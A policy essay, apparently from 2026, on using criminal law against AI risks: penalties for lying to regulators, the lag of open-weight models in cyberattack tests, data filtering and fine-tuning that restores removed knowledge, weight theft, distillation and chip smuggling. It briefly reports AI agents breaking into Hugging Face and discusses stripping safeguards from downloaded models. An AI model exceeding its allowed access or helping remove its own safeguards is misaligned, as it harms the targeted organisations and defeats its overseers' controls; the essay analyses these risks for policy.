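All of these controls depend on honest reporting. Auditors can't judge a safeguard if the company has hidden its worst test results, and officials can't order a shutdown over an incident they never hear about. A narrow criminal law could punish anyone who knowingly lies to a regulator or licensed auditor about a dangerous capability, or who hides a result the company is legally required to disclose. Legislators could also make it a crime to wilfully ignore an emergency order.

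American law already punishes some kinds of deception. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes an important false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years. But a company can legally withhold a result if no law requires it to report one. It is also less clear that these statutes cover a lie to a private auditor or in a report on a company's website. The draft Great American AI Act forbids knowingly false statements in such reports, with an exception for reasonable ones made in good faith, but the penalty is civil. Congress could keep that wording and add a prison term for the worst cases.

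Lying to the government about a model is easier to prove than building a dangerous one. Under a ban, prosecutors must persuade a jury that the model had a forbidden capability and that the defendant disregarded the risk. In a deception case, they can compare the internal test report with what the company told the government. They must still show that the defendant knew the statement was false, but emails and colleagues' testimony may provide that evidence. If the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, as Nagin concludes, a short sentence for lying could deter more people than a 20-year sentence that prosecutors rarely obtain.

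Criminalizing deception also gives researchers better incentives than a ban, because they are safe if they report a bad test result. Under a ban, that result can become evidence against the researcher who ordered the test. The draft protects whistle-blowers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal AI law, so making it illegal to hide a result would also protect a colleague who reveals it.

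Prosecutors have used this approach against carmakers. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. In 2017 an American court sentenced one of its engineers, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years for their parts in the deception. Neither case required a law against building diesel engines. Such cases can fail. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a former Boeing pilot whom prosecutors had accused of deceiving regulators about the 737 MAX airliner.

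A legislature could apply the same idea to people who lie to a developer to obtain restricted features. Such a law would expose both the front company and middlemen who resell their access to prosecution. It would do little to deter an intelligence officer abroad, but a front company often needs a respectable local director, whom the police can arrest.

Making deception a crime would not be enough by itself. A developer who never tests a model has no results to hide, so the law would also have to require testing. Lawyers might encourage companies to write reports too vague to prove false, unless the regulator specified which results to include.

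The Californian researcher released her model despite her colleague's memo. If she had told a regulator that the tests found no danger, the memo would be strong evidence of a crime, whether or not an attack followed. If she had reported the result accurately and released the model anyway, she would not be guilty of deception, but the public would still be in danger. To prevent that release, the regulator would need the power to forbid it.

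## Open weights, stolen weights and chips

A regulator that wants to keep a model's weights from spreading has to act before they are released. If it ordered the Californian researcher's company to withdraw the model a day later, the company could delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but strangers would still have the copies they had downloaded. A stolen copy is just as hard to recover. Chips are easier to control, because each chip can be in only one place and customs officers can seize it. The United States has therefore also tried to limit what rival states can do with AI by restricting their access to chips.

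### What survives a download

Of a hosted model's safeguards, only the trained refusals come with a download, and a user can train those away.

The refusals are often weak to begin with. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the tests, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

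The largest open-weight models need expensive computers. This is some obstacle to a person working alone, but he can rent them, and the obstacle does not last long. In *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card catch up with the best models within a year or less.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first did as well on a test as a given open-weight model. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Seven months earlier, Epoch had put the lag at around three months.

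The lag seems to be longer for computer attacks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a long attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

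Other tests suggest that the gap is smaller. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came close to Claude Mythos Preview in some of Anthropic's tests, four months after Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a reason to raise the alarm, but it was also admitting that a free model had nearly caught up with one it would not sell to the public. Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on general ability (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

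These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of four months would then be nearly eight. But in the private tests, the testers often ran Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may have made the models perform worse.

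The gap between models can also be much larger on the hardest tasks than it is on average. AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and counted how many each model exploited with the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best American models did this for 20 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. A model well behind the best can therefore still be good enough to use against a badly defended organisation.

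### What a penalty in one country buys

By the estimates above, a law that makes only American hosted models safer delays attackers who need the best available help by three to eight months, and doesn't delay those who need only what last year's models could do.

An American law against releasing weights would achieve less, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. When Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. If such a law had kept Ergo off the internet, attackers could have downloaded Kimi instead.

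A law that stopped American companies from building more capable models might delay such models for longer than Chinese companies' lag suggests. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that Chinese companies could not keep up without American help. If that is right, they would advance more slowly without newer American models to learn from, but they would still advance and eventually overtake the American companies.

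### What defenders do with the months

A delay helps only if defenders use it. The first attempt to measure whether they do concerns Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave large companies early access to Mythos Preview. According to the research summary in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, 13 of those companies disclosed about 120% more security flaws than expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology companies without access, or about 36 extra flaws per company each month.

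At that rate, the 13 companies would disclose about 1,900 extra flaws in four months (36 × 13 × 4) and 3,300 in seven. The real benefit may be much smaller, because Anthropic chose the companies and they may have been improving faster than others anyway. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, their gain was about 40%, which would mean roughly 600 extra flaws in four months. The study also counted disclosed flaws, which remain dangerous until customers install the repair.

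That last delay is a growing problem. Epoch's researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could work out how to exploit flaws in Firefox from fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software makers could shorten the delay by sending out fixes as soon as they publish them.

Some officials already assume that the head start is ending. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict these abilities to well-meaning people. In that case, a penalty on developers would be a way to gain time for repairs, and it would need to come with public money for them.

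### The dispute over open release

People who defend open release begin with its benefits to users, and AISI lists several. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. A business can adapt the model to its work and rely on it, since nobody else can change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights.

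Open-weight models also lower prices through competition. The evaluation company Vals had models attack simulated company networks, and a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. Mediafax reports that each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. A small security firm that can't afford the OpenAI model, or hasn't passed OpenAI's vetting, can still test its clients' defences with the DeepSeek model, but a criminal can use it to test those defences too.

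When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the French safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

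The main argument against open release is that nobody can reverse it if it proves to be a mistake. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open-weight models, so these get less scrutiny than models a company can withdraw.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 was by then about as capable, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Companies then disclosed a wave of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He still expects more frequent attacks rather than new kinds of attack.

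Lambert's evidence covers only the first weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, and investigators rarely find out when an attacker has run a model on his own computer. His argument is also about software, which engineers can repair much faster than scientists can develop a defence against a disease. Someone could consistently accept the open release of a model that is good at finding software flaws and oppose the release of one that gives novices real help with a biological weapon. A criminal law could make the same distinction, although some models do both.

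### Whether removing dangerous knowledge lasts

A determined person who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for several models, with little effect on the models' other abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such texts. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards could resist.

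Filtering protects well against a novice, who would have to find a large amount of specialised text and know how to train a model on it. It protects less well against a skilled group. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a question, so an attacker who already had the right documents could get help with them. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has learned.

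Later work has produced mixed results. Researchers at Anthropic tried to concentrate the unwanted knowledge in one part of a model during training so that they could then delete that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did after an older method of removal, though their models were even smaller. Another group found that Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect people out of its training data, regained some of the missing ability after further training on such viruses. Removal therefore seems to make misuse harder but not impossible.

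Filtering training data is also much harder for computer attacks than for biological weapons. A developer can leave out most texts about dangerous biological viruses and still have a good general chatbot, but a model that has learned to write and repair software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

A developer can test how long its safeguards would last by attacking its own model before release. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as its staff could make it in biology and hacking. They found that the copy was still less capable than OpenAI's best hosted model of the time and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. A law could require this test, which would give the word "reckless" a clearer meaning. A developer who released a model without the test, or despite a bad result, would have consciously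 taken a risk that she could not undo.

### Stolen weights

A developer that does not publish its weights still has to protect them from theft. A 2024 RAND study on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
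| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

No company is known to have reached level 5, which RAND expected to require years of research and government help. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 for its most capable models was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated states. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's levels as targets for models with dangerous abilities, which does not mean the company has met them.

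A simple precaution against theft is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights each day. The weights of a large model may take up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy everything, and would have to go unnoticed throughout. Anthropic uses a limit of this kind. The limit does not stop an employee who can change it, so developers also have to restrict access and require a second person's approval.

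The timing of protections matters as much as their level. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered what the American government could do if a foreign state stole a powerful model. They warned that a theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond, and recommended having protections in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems.

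A penalty for careless security might get developers to do this sooner. It would suit levels 2 and 3, where the precautions are well known and a company that omits them is saving money by putting the public at risk. It would be unfair at level 5, because no company can defeat a great power's intelligence service alone. If an open-weight model as good as a stolen one appears four to seven months after the theft, the thief has gained only those months. They may still matter a great deal to a state that wants to attack before its enemies have repaired their systems.

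### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a hosted model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. The average account sent fewer than 700 questions, no more than a busy honest customer might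 send, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic used them to argue for stricter chip controls, which would also hurt its competitors. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the copying improved the Chinese models either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model was comparatively weak at computer attacks. One possible reason is that a hosted model that refuses to help with attacks produces few examples to copy. If so, refusals protect against rival developers as well as ordinary users. However, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview only a few weeks after the Kimi K3 test.

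Criminal law has played little part in stopping distillation. Distillation breaks a company's terms of service but is not clearly a crime, and the people responsible are mostly in China. Developers can do more by checking who their customers are and closing suspicious accounts. Penalizing developers who fail to do so would be an odd way to prevent copying, since they already have a strong commercial reason to stop it.

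### What export controls limit

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls are meant to limit how large a model Chinese developers can train and how many copies they can run at once. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, but that China's best models are only about six months behind. The gap might well be smaller without the controls, but China has still built capable models.

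Export controls do even less to stop a state from using a model it already has. An attempt in Vals's tests cost $2 or $3 with the DeepSeek model. A military agency could pay for thousands of attempts for the price of one advanced chip, so a chip shortage would hardly restrict it. Planning a biological attack would take even less computing power. Export controls can delay the next model, but that helps only if it is dangerous in some way that current models are not.

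American policy has also changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any it could legally sell there before. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for each sale, and officials consider applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the number sold to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers. The American government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips. China has itself limited purchases because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

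The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. A bipartisan group introduced the Senate version, US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on 30 April, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee.

### Prosecuting the smugglers

Anyone who wilfully breaks American export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. These laws punish people who know they are supplying a forbidden customer, whereas the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require only recklessness. Knowledge is often easier to prove in a smuggling case, because the defendants leave evidence such as false labels, forged papers and payments from abroad.

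In one case, Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors in Texas announced in December 2025 that Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty to crimes involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which they had exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other men and alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. On the day of the prosecutors' announcement, Trump said he would allow licensed sales of the H200.

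In March 2026, prosecutors in New York brought a larger case, charging three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and sent many on to China, and that the defendants set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

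Nobody knows how many advanced chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, Hsu's $160 million would have bought about 5,300 chips. That is 4% of the middle estimate but more than half of the lowest, so it is unclear whether Operation Gatekeeper broke up a minor supplier or a major one.

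The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and that sellers there were charging about 50% more than the US price for some servers. At that premium, a smuggler who buys a chip for $30,000 and sells it for $45,000 breaks even if the authorities seize one chip in three. Fear of prison would make smugglers demand a higher premium and would deter some people altogether.

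Most of this evidence comes from before the prosecutions, so it can't show whether they reduced the flow. Researchers would need to track prices and quantities in China after each case. If the number of chips fell while the premium rose, that would suggest the prosecutions had frightened suppliers away, but if both fell, buyers would more likely have switched to something else, such as Chinese chips or licensed H200s.

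Prosecutions have some effect even if they only raise the price of chips. At a 50% premium, $300 million buys chips that would sell for $200 million in America, a third fewer than the same money would buy there. A start-up might have to train a smaller model as a result, though a government that wanted the chips for its military would probably pay the premium.

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, often legally, instead of smuggling them. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department control such rentals. A data-centre owner is easier to find than a smuggler and can cut off a customer at once. But the owner would have to know who the customer was, and a Chinese company could hide its identity by renting through a front company in a third country.
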